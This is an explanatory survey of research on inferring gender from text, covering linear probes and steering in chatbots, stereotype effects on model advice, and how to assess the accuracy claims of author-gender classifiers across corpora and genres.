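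Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to formal language, frequent irony and a lack of explicit gender markers. It probably also mattered that the models had only one speech to judge from, whereas GPT-4o had hundreds of comments for many users in the Reddit studies, and that a politician discussing fisheries policy has little reason to mention a spouse. Staff may also have drafted some of the speeches. Fine-tuning Llama and Mistral on labelled examples did not reduce their bias towards "male".

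### Estimates inside a chatbot

*Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) surveyed 240 Americans, who did only slightly better than chance at predicting what a model could infer from a text, so few users are likely to expect a chatbot to estimate their gender during a conversation about something else. The estimate may not appear in the chatbot's replies, so researchers look for it in the model's internal calculations.

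A transformer holds a vector for each token and updates it in one layer after another. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each vector has 2,880 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to predict something about the user from one of these vectors. To build one for gender, researchers

1. write short conversations in which the user states a gender, so that the correct label is known;
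2. run each conversation through the model without changing the model's weights, and record the vector *h* for a chosen token at every layer;
3. fit weights *w* and a bias *b* at each layer, so that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men;
4. test the probes on conversations they haven't seen, and keep those from the layers that work best;
5. apply them to conversations in which the user never mentions gender.

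The probe uses the same formula as the final step of a fine-tuned transformer, but training changes only the probe. If a classifier this simple succeeds, the model must already represent the user's gender, or something closely correlated with it, along a direction in its vectors.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on four open models with 2,500 artificial prompts. Each prompt also mentioned someone unlike the user, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. This kept the probes from confusing the writer with the person discussed, which is the difference between AS and ABOUT. Probes on the three larger models had an AUC above 0.98, and those on the smallest, OLMo 2 1B, had one above 0.92. The probes still worked when users implied their gender with phrases such as "as a father".

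The researchers then gave the models prompts that mentioned only a name, a job or an interest. On Magistral, a French model, the probe predicted the usual gender of first names in American census records with an AUC of 0.989. Jobs also shifted the estimate. On Qwen3, a Chinese model, the probe's "female" scores for 50 occupations had a rank correlation of 0.866 with the share of women in each. For a male nurse, though, the job moves the estimate in the wrong direction, towards "female".

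The associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could measure the share of women among the people it mentions in each occupation or sport. These shares correlated with the model's internal gender estimates at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports.

The phrasing of a request may matter more than the name at the end of it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes distinguished phrasing associated with women from phrasing associated with men with 98.8% accuracy, but predicted the gender of the sign-off name with only 71.7% accuracy. This seems to conflict with the result for names on Magistral, but the methods differ. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used prompts that served only to introduce the user by name, and read the vector for the last token. *It's How You Ask* averaged the vectors for all the tokens in a message,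 which would dilute the effect of a single name.

In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar directions for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open-weight chatbots, and called them a "User Model".

### From reading a vector to changing it

A successful probe shows that information about gender is present in the vectors, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the vectors and see whether the answers change. This is called steering. Adding α times the probe's weights to *h* changes the probe's score to

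w·(h + αw) + b = (w·h + b) + α|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the original score is −0.4, which gives a 40% probability of "female". If |w|² is 0.5 and α is 2, the score rises by 1 to 0.6 and the probability to 65%. A larger α pushes it further, and a negative one pushes it towards "male".

This calculation guarantees that the probe's output will change, but not that the chatbot's writing will. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered a model along the gender direction while having it guess whether the user's first name was Luna or Max. Its answers shifted from Max to Luna as they increased α, so the direction affects what the model writes, at least when the question is about the user's identity.

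### Stereotypes against the user's own statement

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether a user's stated gender determines the gender that Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B infer. They criticise earlier probe research by Yida Chen and colleagues for training on conversations that a language model had written. Those conversations conveyed a user's gender largely through stereotypes, so a probe trained on them could not separate gender from stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control exactly what the user revealed.

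Each conversation began with an introduction and continued for six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The user either stated a demographic group, such as a gender, or did not. The topics were neutral, such as bread and watching films, or stereotypical, such as beer for men. In the conversations most relevant to gender, the user stated one gender and then talked about things associated with another. A man might ask for advice about designing clothes.

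To measure which gender the model inferred, the researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and applied a probe to the resulting vectors. The probe classified the user as "female", "male", "non-binary" or "no information". The researchers also calculated −log *p* for each possible ending, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. Finally, they posed as the user and either asked directly ("What is my gender?") or requested advice or stories in which the user's gender would be relevant. None of these additions remained in the conversation afterwards.

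When users did not state their gender, stereotypical topics shifted all three models' internal estimates for many groups. Mentioning women's stereotypical interests made the probe more likely to answer "female" for Gemma and Llama, but the change for OLMo was not statistically significant. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time, so asking a chatbot what it has assumed is a poor way to find out.

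Stating a gender reduced the shift but did not always prevent it. According to the probes, Llama's estimate differed from the user's stated gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where stereotypes conflicted with that gender. Gemma was affected more widely. For non-binary users who mentioned stereotypically male or female interests, its probe indicated the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one. When the topics suggested a gender other than the stated one, Gemma's replies to indirect questions also mentioned that gender more often, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

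These percentages describe scripted users who raise one stereotypical topic after another for six rounds. Real conversations are more mixed, so errors may be less frequent in them. The lists of foods and hobbies also mostly reflect American stereotypes. The probes were trained on introductions, where they reached 100% accuracy, and may be less reliable later in a conversation. Gemma's answers don't depend on a probe, so they are better evidence in this respect.

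Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected much of the problem by steering each model towards the group the user had named. With steering, that group was the least surprising ending in more than 77% of cases by the end of the conversation, and in all cases for many groups. Steering too strongly ruined the answers, which eventually consisted only of the group's name.

Steering worked poorly for users who had not stated a gender. Pushing the models towards "no information" made their answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often. The probe had learned this category from introductions that omitted demographic facts, so steering towards it may not make a model treat users neutrally. A company could use the method to make a model respect what users say about themselves, but not yet to stop it from guessing the gender of users who haven't stated one.

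### Answers that differ with the assumed gender

A model's internal estimate of gender matters most to users if it changes the help they get. As Neplenbroek and colleagues report, Yida Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that a chatbot gave longer, more detailed answers to users it inferred were men. Chen's team also built a dashboard that shows users what the chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it.

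Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied GPT-5's career advice. They gave the model a remembered fact about the user's sport, like the facts commercial chatbots store between conversations. The user then asked which of two jobs would suit them, one stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. The researchers tested 200 such pairs, five times each. GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women.

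That is a gap of 20 points, but it may be larger. The paper's methods section describes the measure as the share of recommendations that fit the stereotype. If the reported figures follow that description, 62.5% of the jobs recommended to people with female-associated sports were *female*-stereotyped, and the gap is about 45 points.

When users asked the same question "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for more information. A test that used only questions stating the user's gender would have found almost no bias. But the experiment doesn't prove that gender caused the difference. GPT-5 might advise a boxer and a dancer differently because boxing also suggests a taste for risk or physical work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not inspect GPT-5's vectors, so they chose the sports using probes on open models.

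Their experiment with names has less of this problem. They stored a first name in GPT-OSS's memory and asked it to suggest a sport. It recommended dance, hip-hop and Zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to those with male-sounding names. With only five names of each kind, associations with age or class could still have contributed to the difference.

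To test the effect of gender more directly, Yang and colleagues asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament would vote based on their speeches, changing only the gender stated in the prompt. Mistral Large was right 77.83% of the time when the prompt described every member as male, but only 70.64% when it described them all as female. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

Stored memories could make such differences last longer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, and that in 2025 its memory began to draw on all of a user's past conversations. A remark about a sport or a recipe could then affect the advice someone gets months later, even if they don't mention it again.

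## How to test a claimed accuracy

Published accuracies for author gender inference range from 52% to 91%, according to a survey that Chen, Roth and Falenska cite in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling* (2024). The tests behind these figures differ widely, so two classifiers with the same accuracy may not be equally good. Five questions help to interpret a figure: how it compares with the majority baseline, what the recall is for each gender, whether the same authors appear in training and testing, how much text the classifier had per author, and whether it was also tested on text from another source.

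*Automatic Gender Identification from Text* (Younkin, Litvak and Rabaev, 2024) is a good example because it reports a high accuracy and gives enough detail to examine it. The researchers trained eight types of classifier on BookSCE, a collection of 8,222 books from the sixteenth century to the present, mostly from the free online library Project Gutenberg. The best classifier, OpenAI's GPT-2, correctly identified the author's gender for 92.5% of the test books.

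The gender labels come from historical records of authorship. Rabaev, Litvak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Competition on Automatic Classification of Literary Epochs* that they collected details about authors automatically from the Gutenberg site and sources such as Wikipedia, and checked a random sample by hand. For the gender study, the researchers deleted the first tenth of each book, where the author's name usually appears.

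### The majority baseline

Men wrote 709 of the 897 test books and women wrote 188, so a program that always answers "male" is right 79.0% of the time. Younkin and colleagues don't include this baseline in their results, so the table below adds it. The last column is the average of recall for men and recall for women, which is also the accuracy each classifier would have on a test set with equal numbers of books by men and women.

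| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall for women | Recall for men | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.5% | 78.4% | 96.3% | 87.4% |
| XLNet | 90.7% | 73.5% | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| XGBoost | 85.3% | 40.2% | 97.1% | 68.7% |
| Logistic regression | 84.1% | 57.6% | 91.2% | 74.4% |
| SVM | 80.9% | 53.8% | 88.2% | 71.0% |
| Always "male" | 79.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| T5 | 77.8% | 2.1% | 97.8% | 50.0% |
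| BERT | 73.9% | 16.0% | 89.4% | 52.7% |
| RoBERTa | 71.1% | 7.0% | 88.4% | 47.7% |

GPT-2 passes this check easily. It made about 67 mistakes, compared with 188 for the program that always answers "male". The SVM's accuracy of 80.9% is less than two points above the baseline.

The transformers BERT, RoBERTa and T5 scored below the baseline. T5 correctly labelled only about four of the 188 books by women. RoBERTa's "female" labels were right 14% of the time. Women wrote 21% of the test books, so labelling books "female" at random would have been right more often.

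Younkin and colleagues suggest that these models' designs may suit literary texts poorly. The 2023 competition, in which entrants identified the period of books from the same collection, gives this some support. The team using RoBERTa scored 66.0%, the lowest of the six teams listed, while the winners reached 79.4% with a small network that used word frequencies. But scores below the baseline can also result from a problem in training, and GPT-2 and XLNet are transformers too. The figures for BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are not good evidence of what such models can do with books.

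### Recall for each gender

XGBoost combines many small decision trees, while logistic regression turns a weighted sum of word frequencies into a probability. XGBoost has the higher accuracy, but it misclassified about 60% of the books by women, and its average recall is almost six points lower. Its accuracy is higher because it predicted "male" more often and men wrote most of the books in the test set. On a balanced test set, logistic regression would be more accurate.

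GPT-2 also classifies men correctly more often than women. On a balanced set, its accuracy would drop from 92.5% to about 87% if its recall for each gender stayed the same. Younkin and colleagues warn of this imbalance and propose adding more books by women or giving mistakes on them more weight in training.

A user of the classifier usually wants to know something else: how likely a given answer is to be right. This depends on how many women there are among the authors. Suppose someone runs GPT-2 on books by 1,000 authors, 100 of them women. It would label 78.4 of the women "female", on average. It would also give that label to 3.7% of the 900 men, or 33.3 of them. The share of "female" labels that are right is then

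78.4 / (78.4 + 33.3) = 70.2%

so about three in ten of the authors it calls women would be men. The same calculation for other groups gives the following results.

| Women among the authors | Accuracy | Always "male" | "Female" labels that are right | "Male" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 50% | 95% | 82% |
| 21% (BookSCE) | 93% | 79% | 85% | 94% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 98% |
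| 5% | 95% | 95% | 53% | 99% |

As the proportion of women in the sample falls, GPT-2's accuracy rises but its "female" labels become less reliable. Once fewer than about 4.5% of the authors are women, always answering "male" is more accurate than GPT-2, even though this mislabels every woman.

### Authors on both sides of the split

A classifier trained on eight novels by George Eliot, all labelled "female", may get the ninth right by recognising Eliot, without learning anything that applies to other women. Developers can prevent this by putting all of each author's work in either the training set or the test set.

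Younkin and colleagues describe a split by book, with 6,428 "unique books" for training. The preprint of their article mentions a random split for logistic regression. Neither version gives the number of authors or mentions keeping each author's books in the same set. If the researchers split the books at random, some authors almost certainly have books in both the training and test sets. The training set has 78% of the books, so if an author has two books and one is in the test set, there is a 78% chance that the other is in the training set. If an author has three books and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is about 95%.

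The possible effect on the score is large. Suppose that 70% of the test books were by authors the classifier had already seen, and that it got 98% of those right. To reach 92.5% overall, it would need an accuracy on the other books of only

(0.925 − 0.70 × 0.98) / 0.30 = 79.7%

which is barely better than always answering "male". The 70% and 98% are invented, and GPT-2 may do much better than this on new authors. A test that kept authors apart would settle the matter. Koppel and colleagues' limit of three documents per author reduced this problem in their 2002 study.

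Keeping each author's books together in either the training set or the test set requires care with names. Younkin and colleagues list *Romola* under Mary Ann Evans in one part of the article and under her pen name, George Eliot, in another. A program that grouped books by recorded name could put some of her books in the training set and others in the test set.

Their test on pen names has a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-2, XLNet and logistic regression on the rest of BookSCE, then tested them on 12 books by women who published under men's names. GPT-2 classified ten of the books as written by women, XLNet nine and logistic regression four. But nine of the 12 books are by Eliot, two by Vernon Lee and one by Anne Brontë, and if BookSCE has any other books by these three, they were in the training set.

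Even if the 12 books were unrelated, getting ten right would be compatible with a true recall of about 55% to 95%. The correct answer was "female" for every book, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 missed *Middlemarch* because Eliot's psychological depth and realism may resemble the style of male authors of the time. This explanation is hard to assess from one book, especially as GPT-2 correctly labelled seven of her other novels and stories.

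### How much text per author

Classifiers do better with more text from each author, so a score for whole books or years of blogging doesn't apply to an email. Suppose a classifier is right about 60% of single posts, and takes a majority vote over 25 posts by the same person. It gets the person right if at least 13 of the 25 answers are right. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is

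Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of 25. The sum is about 85%. Nothing about the classifier has changed, but its advertised accuracy could be 60% or 85%.

As with the PAN 2018 tweets, the errors are not independent in practice. If the classifier labels 70% of posts correctly for three-quarters of authors but only 30% for the rest, its accuracy per post is still 60%, but voting helps much less.

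| Posts per author | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in a quarter of authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

In the last column, accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however much each author writes. More posts make the classifier more likely to misclassify the quarter of authors whose writing is misleading.

Authorship verification, deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, is a parallel case. *GerAV* (2026) reports that accuracy on German texts was 9 points higher when the models read several of a person's messages joined together than in its other tests.

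Accuracy can be low on very short texts. In an Italian competition described in *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Cross-Genre Gender Prediction (GxG) Task* (Dell'Orletta and Nissim, 2018), entrants classified single tweets of about 20 tokens on average, and their average accuracy was 55.2%. Three years earlier, the best system at PAN had scored 86% on Italian Twitter users, using a collection of tweets from each. Dell'Orletta and Nissim suspect that the older score is inflated because systems partly learned to model authors rather than gender. But having more text per user would be enough to explain much of the gap.

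Longer texts are not always easier to classify. Newspaper articles were the longest texts in the Italian competition, averaging over 500 tokens, and also the hardest to classify. The organisers attribute this to the conventions of journalism and note that editors may have revised the articles.

Younkin and colleagues don't explain how they turned a whole novel into one answer in the BookSCE study, so it is unclear how much text GPT-2 needed. The 92.5% accuracy could depend on a few pages of each book or on all of it.

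### Testing on another source

A classifier can pass all these checks and still fail on a different kind of text. Chen and colleagues tested seven types of classifier for this, using the Blog Authorship Corpus and the English and Spanish online conversations from PAN's 2013 competition. All the writers had reported their own gender. The researchers joined each writer's posts into a single text, so each writer counted as one example, and used equal numbers of men and women, so the majority baseline was 50%.

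They then trained each classifier on one English source and tested it on both. The figures are averages over six training runs.

| Classifier | Conversations, trained on conversations | Conversations, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on blogs | Blogs, trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 60% | 51% | 76% | 57% |
| Decision tree | 54% | 46% | 63% | 50% |
| Random forest | 58% | 51% | 65% | 50% |
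| Naive Bayes | 53% | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| BERT | 61% | 53% | 76% | 65% |
| RoBERTa | 64% | 55% | 79% | 69% |
| XLNet | 60% | 55% | 77% | 68% |

RoBERTa was the best or joint best in every column. Its accuracy on blogs fell from 79% to 69% when it was trained on conversations instead of blogs, and its accuracy on conversations fell from 64% to 55% when it was trained on blogs instead of conversations. Someone who saw only the 79% figure would badly overestimate how well the blog-trained model does on conversations.

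Only the simpler classifiers, which rely on word frequencies, dropped close to the baseline, although Chen and colleagues conclude that all of them did. RoBERTa kept 19 of its 29 points above chance on blogs. The researchers also advise preferring simple classifiers because people can inspect how they work, but these can be much less accurate than RoBERTa on a kind of text they weren't trained on. When tested on blogs, logistic regression was only three points behind RoBERTa if both had trained on blogs, but 12 points behind if both had trained on conversations.

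Two differences between the sources complicate the comparison. The blogs have about 7,000 words per author in the test set and the conversations about 500, which probably helps explain why blogs were easier. The conversation training set has nearly 76,000 authors and the blog training set about 4,200, so part of the fall from 64% to 55% may come from having fewer authors to learn from rather than from the change of source. The number of authors can't explain the fall on blogs, where the classifiers with the larger training set did worse.

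BERT reached 72% on Spanish conversations and RoBERTa 71%. Both did better than on English conversations, even though the Spanish test texts were less than half as long. This may be because Spanish adjectives, like Arabic ones, often show the writer's gender.

### Why the classifiers didn't transfer

To find out what had changed between the sources, Chen and colleagues measured 46 features of each English author's writing, such as sentence complexity, parts of speech and emotional words, and checked which were associated with gender. Several associations appeared in only one source. Readability measures were associated with male authors only in the blogs, and adjectives were associated with gender only in the conversations. Of the syntactic features, only auxiliary verbs and the names of people, places and organisations were associated with gender in both.

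Associations could reverse between languages. Women used more adjectives than men in the English conversations, but men used more in the Spanish ones. A classifier that had learned the English pattern would have counted adjectives in the Spanish conversations as evidence for the wrong gender.

The direction of the significant features is more informative than their number. The conversations showed many more significant features, but that collection had 18 times as many authors, so a statistical test can detect much smaller differences in it. The readability result is more convincing because it appeared only in the smaller collection.

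The researchers also looked at how RoBERTa's mistakes varied with topic. They divided the English conversation training set into five parts, trained on four and predicted the gender of each author in the fifth, then repeated this until they had a prediction for every author. A separate program sorted the texts into 100 topics.

RoBERTa tended to mislabel people who wrote about topics more common among the other gender. It often labelled men who wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture as women, and women who wrote about games as men. It also made many mistakes about both genders on the most common topic, websites and marketing. This topic and the one on handbags suggest that some of the texts may be advertising, which would be weak evidence about the person who posted it.

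The researchers' counts of these predictions also give the recall for each gender. RoBERTa correctly classified 66% of the women and 52% of the men, so its overall accuracy of 59% hides a tendency to predict "female". It correctly classified only 37% of the teenage boys. On blogs, its recall was about 79% for both women and men, so a developer who checked recall only there would have missed the problem.

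Younkin and colleagues report no comparable test. The pen-name books came from the same collection, and all their data is Western literature. One test would be to run GPT-2 on modern novels outside Project Gutenberg, or on the British National Corpus, where Koppel and colleagues' method failed to transfer between fiction and non-fiction.

### Competitions across genres

Some shared tasks, competitions in which every team works on the same data, have used the same kind of test. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes one in which teams trained models on tweets and then classified other kinds of text, such as blogs and reviews. *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (Vanmassenhove, Moryossef and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best gender scores were 76% for English, 73% for Spanish and 62% for Dutch. It also cites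 a later analysis which found that models transferred well only between similar kinds of text.

The 2018 Italian competition covered five genres: tweets, YouTube comments, schoolchildren's essays, newspaper articles and personal diaries. For each genre, teams submitted predictions from models trained on that genre and from models trained only on the other four. *Overview of the Cross-Genre Gender Prediction Shared Task on Dutch at CLIN29* (Haagsma, Kreutz and colleagues, 2019) describes a Dutch competition held the following year, which used tweets, YouTube comments and news. Both competitions balanced the gender labels, so random guessing would be right about half the time. These are the average accuracies of all the systems.

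| Test texts | Trained on the same genre | Trained on other genres |
|---|---|---|
| Italian diaries | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Italian children's essays | 58.0% | 55.5% |
| Italian tweets | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Italian YouTube comments | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Italian journalism | 51.8% | 48.8% |
| All Italian genres | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Dutch tweets | 61.4% | 54.3% |
| Dutch YouTube comments | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Dutch news | 60.1% | 53.2% |
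| All Dutch genres | 60.6% | 53.7% |

When the genre changed, the Italian systems lost about two-fifths of their advantage over the 50% expected from guessing, and the Dutch systems lost about two-thirds. Dell'Orletta and Nissim describe the Italian drop as smaller than one would expect, but the Italian systems' accuracy was not far above 50% to begin with.

The Italian organisers also looked at recall and found that nearly all the systems, when trained on other genres, labelled almost every newspaper article "female" and almost every YouTube comment "male". A classifier with an accuracy near 50% may therefore be giving everyone the same label rather than guessing at random. This matters to the people being labelled, because a classifier that always answers "female" would call every male journalist a woman.

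In the Dutch competition, Vanmassenhove and colleagues had the best average accuracy both within genres (64.9%) and across them (56.3%). Their system combined 25 neural models, including LSTMs with attention, and weighted each model's vote by its validation accuracy minus 50%. A model with 55% accuracy got a weight of 0.05, while one with 40% got −0.10, so its votes counted toward the other gender.

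The team also entered a version without the extra data, which was about 72,000 Dutch texts from two other collections. Adding those texts raised the cross-genre average only from 56.1% to 56.3%. After trying many methods, the researchers wondered whether to expect further improvement on this kind of task for Dutch.

Some of the scores within genres may have been affected by having the same authors in the training and test sets. For Italian, the same 155 children wrote the training and test essays, and some Twitter and YouTube users may also appear in both sets. The Italian organisers made sure that no diarist or journalist did. The Dutch news data has 3,444 articles by 767 journalists, more than four each, and Haagsma and colleagues do not mention separating the journalists in this way. News had the best score within a genre, 68.9%, but the same team scored only 52.6% on news after training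 on social media. The Dutch organisers suggest that this is because there was more news text to train on and because tweets resemble YouTube comments more than either resembles news. A third possible explanation is that the model learned to recognise individual journalists.

### Estimating the share of women in a group

Some users, such as historians, may only need to know what share of an archive women wrote, not each author's gender. Counting the "female" labels gives a biased answer, because the classifier misses some women and labels some men female, and these errors rarely cancel out.

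Someone who knows the error rates can correct for them. If *t* is the share of women labelled "female" (the recall for women), *f* the share of men labelled "female", and π the true share of women, then the share of all authors labelled "female" is

*q* = π*t* + (1 − π)*f*

Solving this for π gives

π = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For GPT-2 on BookSCE, *t* is 0.784 and *f* is 0.037. If it labels 20% of the authors in an archive "female", the estimate is

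(0.20 − 0.037) / (0.784 − 0.037) = 0.163 / 0.747 = 21.8%

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Machine learning researchers call it "adjusted count", and according to *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016), practitioners have used it since at least the 1960s.

The correction assumes that both error rates are the same in the archive as in the test set. As *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) explains, this holds if women's texts in the new data resemble women's texts in the old data, and likewise for men, with only the proportions changing. Chen and colleagues' results make that a poor assumption for a new kind of text. Suppose the archive consists of magazine articles, and the classifier labels 60% of the women and 15% of the men "female". The same 20% then means

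(0.20 − 0.15) / (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.05 / 0.45 = 11.1%

which is about half the earlier estimate. A historian who used the BookSCE rates would report almost twice as many women as there were.

The safest remedy is to measure the rates again on a sample from the archive. If biographical records identify 200 women and 200 men among its authors, and the classifier labels 120 of the women and 30 of the men "female", the rates are 0.60 for women and 0.15 for men. The sample should resemble the rest of the archive, since authors famous enough to have biographies may write differently from obscure ones.

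Even correct rates are estimates, so the result should come with a margin of error. One way to get it is to repeat the calculation many times on randomly resampled data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments, does this 10,000 times, varying the error rates as well as the sample of papers. For GPT-2, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 18% to 26% if the archive has 1,000 authors. That range includes the uncertainty from having tested GPT-2 on only 188 books by women, but the historian could not tell from it that the rates had changed to 0.60 and 0.15.

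The formula can also give impossible answers. If every author were a man, GPT-2 would be expected to label 3.7% of them "female" by mistake. If it labelled only 3% "female", the formula would estimate that −0.9% of the authors were women. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes this problem in medical testing. A negative estimate may be due to chance in a small sample, or the error rates may not apply to the new text.

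The corrected estimate is less stable when the classifier is weak, because the formula divides by *t* − *f*. With GPT-2's rates on BookSCE, a one-point change in the share labelled "female" moves the estimate by 1.3 points. With a classifier that labels 55% of women and 45% of men "female", about as accurate as the average system in the Italian competition, the same change moves it by ten points. *Catching One in Five* (2026) corrects figures from a program that detects only about a fifth of the faults in chatbot conversations. When the program reports faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on what one assumes about its errors. If a classifier labels nearly every article "female", as the Italian systems did with journalism, *t* and *f* are almost equal and no correction can recover the share of women.

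## What the models have learned: topic, genre and stereotype

When a classifier predicts gender well, people often conclude that men and women write differently. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. In the test collection, texts labelled "male" differ from texts labelled "female".
2. The difference remains when men and women write the same kind of text.
3. It holds for men and women in general, and not just for certain groups of them.
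4. It comes from gender itself, and not from something else that varies with gender.

A good score on unfamiliar authors establishes only that the two sets of texts differ. Suppose a website has equal numbers of men and women. On this site, 70% of the women and 30% of the men write diaries, and everyone else writes about the news. Suppose also that both men and women use "I" 60 times per 1,000 words in a diary and 20 times in a news blog. The averages are then

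women: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48

men: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32

Men and women who write the same kind of blog use "I" equally often. A classifier that counted the word could still label every diary "female" and every news blog "male", and it would be right about 70% of the bloggers.

Real collections have similar imbalances. Koolen and van Cranenburgh (2017), in *These are not the Stereotypes You are Looking For*, note that in the spoken part of the British National Corpus, women were more often recorded at home and men at work. They also criticise a study of online reviews for treating phrases about measurements as typical of men. Men and women tended to review different products, such as cars and make-up, and measurements matter more for cars. Topic causes the same problem in authorship attribution. According to *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025), most researchers in that field treat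 it as a threat to the method's validity rather than a question of fairness.

### Diaries and link blogs

*Gender and genre variation in weblogs* (Herring and Paolillo, 2006) tested whether genre could explain the gender differences in real blogs. It compared diary entries, which are about the writer's own life, with "filter" entries, which comment on outside events and often link to other pages. Earlier research by Herring and others had found that women wrote more of the diary blogs and men wrote almost all of the filter blogs.

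The sample had 127 entries from 44 blogs. Women wrote 32 diary entries and 33 filter entries, and men wrote 31 of each. Filter blogs by women were so scarce in the random sample that the researchers had to add blogs they found by following links. They then counted the words that Koppel, Argamon and colleagues had associated with each gender in printed books. The "female" set consisted of personal pronouns, and the "male" set included "the", "a", numbers and quantifiers.

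Diaries contained more of the "female" words and filter entries more of the "male" ones, but the author's gender had no significant overall effect on the use of either set. Five individual features differed by gender. Women used more "we", "he" and quantifiers, while men used more numbers and "you". The results for "you" and quantifiers went against the researchers' predictions.

One man's diary entry about being short of sleep uses "I" 14 times in 194 words, and a woman's entry about the Iraq war uses "the" 11 times in 158 words. A classifier that treated frequent use of "I" as a sign of a female author and frequent use of "the" as a sign of a male author would probably get both wrong.

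Herring and Paolillo also tried the Gender Genie, a website that predicted an author's gender with a version of Koppel and colleagues' method. It predicted gender correctly for 45.5% of the 66 entries they tested from their sample. When they counted "female" as a prediction of diary and "male" as a prediction of filter, 61% of the predictions were correct. Coin tosses would usually score between 38% and 62% on 66 entries, so neither result is clearly different from chance.

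With only 44 bloggers, the study could easily have missed a modest gender difference. It also examined only common grammatical words, and the researchers expected men and women to differ in other ways, such as politeness and assertiveness, even within one genre. But it suggests that much of the style earlier studies attributed to women came from the diary genre.

Holding genre constant may remove part of the effect of gender. If people encourage girls to keep diaries and boys to argue about politics, the choice of genre is one way gender affects writing. Herring and Paolillo accept that men's and women's blogs will often differ because men and women choose different genres. Their result is evidence against the narrower claim that women carry an "involved" style from one kind of writing to another.

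Anna Janssen and Tamar Murachver asked students to write passages on emotional and political subjects. The subject affected the students' language more than anything else did, with more "female" features in the emotional passages and more "male" ones in the political passages. Because the researchers had assigned the subjects, the students' own preferences could not explain the difference.

### Dutch novels

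Koolen and van Cranenburgh found that fiction isn't uniform enough for a fair comparison of male and female authors. Their first collection, the Riddle corpus, has 401 novels that were bestsellers or popular library loans in the Netherlands. It looks balanced by gender, since women wrote 48.9% of the novels and men 47.6%. The rest are by mixed pairs or authors of unknown gender.

They ran the novels through LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as "family" or "anger". Men's and women's novels differed significantly in 48 of its 66 categories, and most of the largest differences fitted stereotypes. Women's novels had more words about emotions and the home, and men's had more about work and numbers. One of the largest differences was in pronouns, which made up 12.58% of the words in women's novels and 10.14% in men's. That gap is 1.22 standard deviations, a measure of how much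 novels by the same gender typically vary. Still, if the percentages follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen novel by a man would have a higher share of pronouns than one by a woman about one time in five.

The differences remained when the researchers looked only at suspense novels and general fiction. But within these categories, the books by men and women differed in other ways. In general fiction, women's books were more often translations, rather than originally in Dutch, than men's were. Dutch suspense includes the "literary thriller", a subgenre with its own style that is typically written by women. Men also rarely read the books by women in this collection, so male and female authors may have been writing for different audiences.

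For a better-controlled comparison, Koolen and van Cranenburgh collected 50 other novels nominated for the two best-known Dutch literary prizes. All were literary fiction written in Dutch by authors from the Netherlands or Belgium. Women wrote 24 of the novels and men wrote 26, including one that a transgender man published before his transition. Each group includes two prize winners.

No LIWC category differed significantly between men and women in this collection. This is weak evidence that they wrote alike, because with only 50 novels a difference has to be large to reach significance. The sizes of the differences are more informative. The differences for work and anger almost vanished, five others grew, and most of the rest shrank only slightly. Men and women used words about the body at similar average rates, but the men varied more, with some using these words less than the women and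 others more.

The researchers also trained an SVM on the Riddle corpus to predict author gender, and tested it on both collections.

| | Riddle novels | Prize nominees |
|---|---|---|
| F1, using whole words | 82.9% | 70.6% |
| F1, using three-character sequences | 80.4% | 66.4% |
| Women recognised, using words | 170 of 196 | 12 of 24 |
| Men recognised, using words | 151 of 191 | 24 of 26 |

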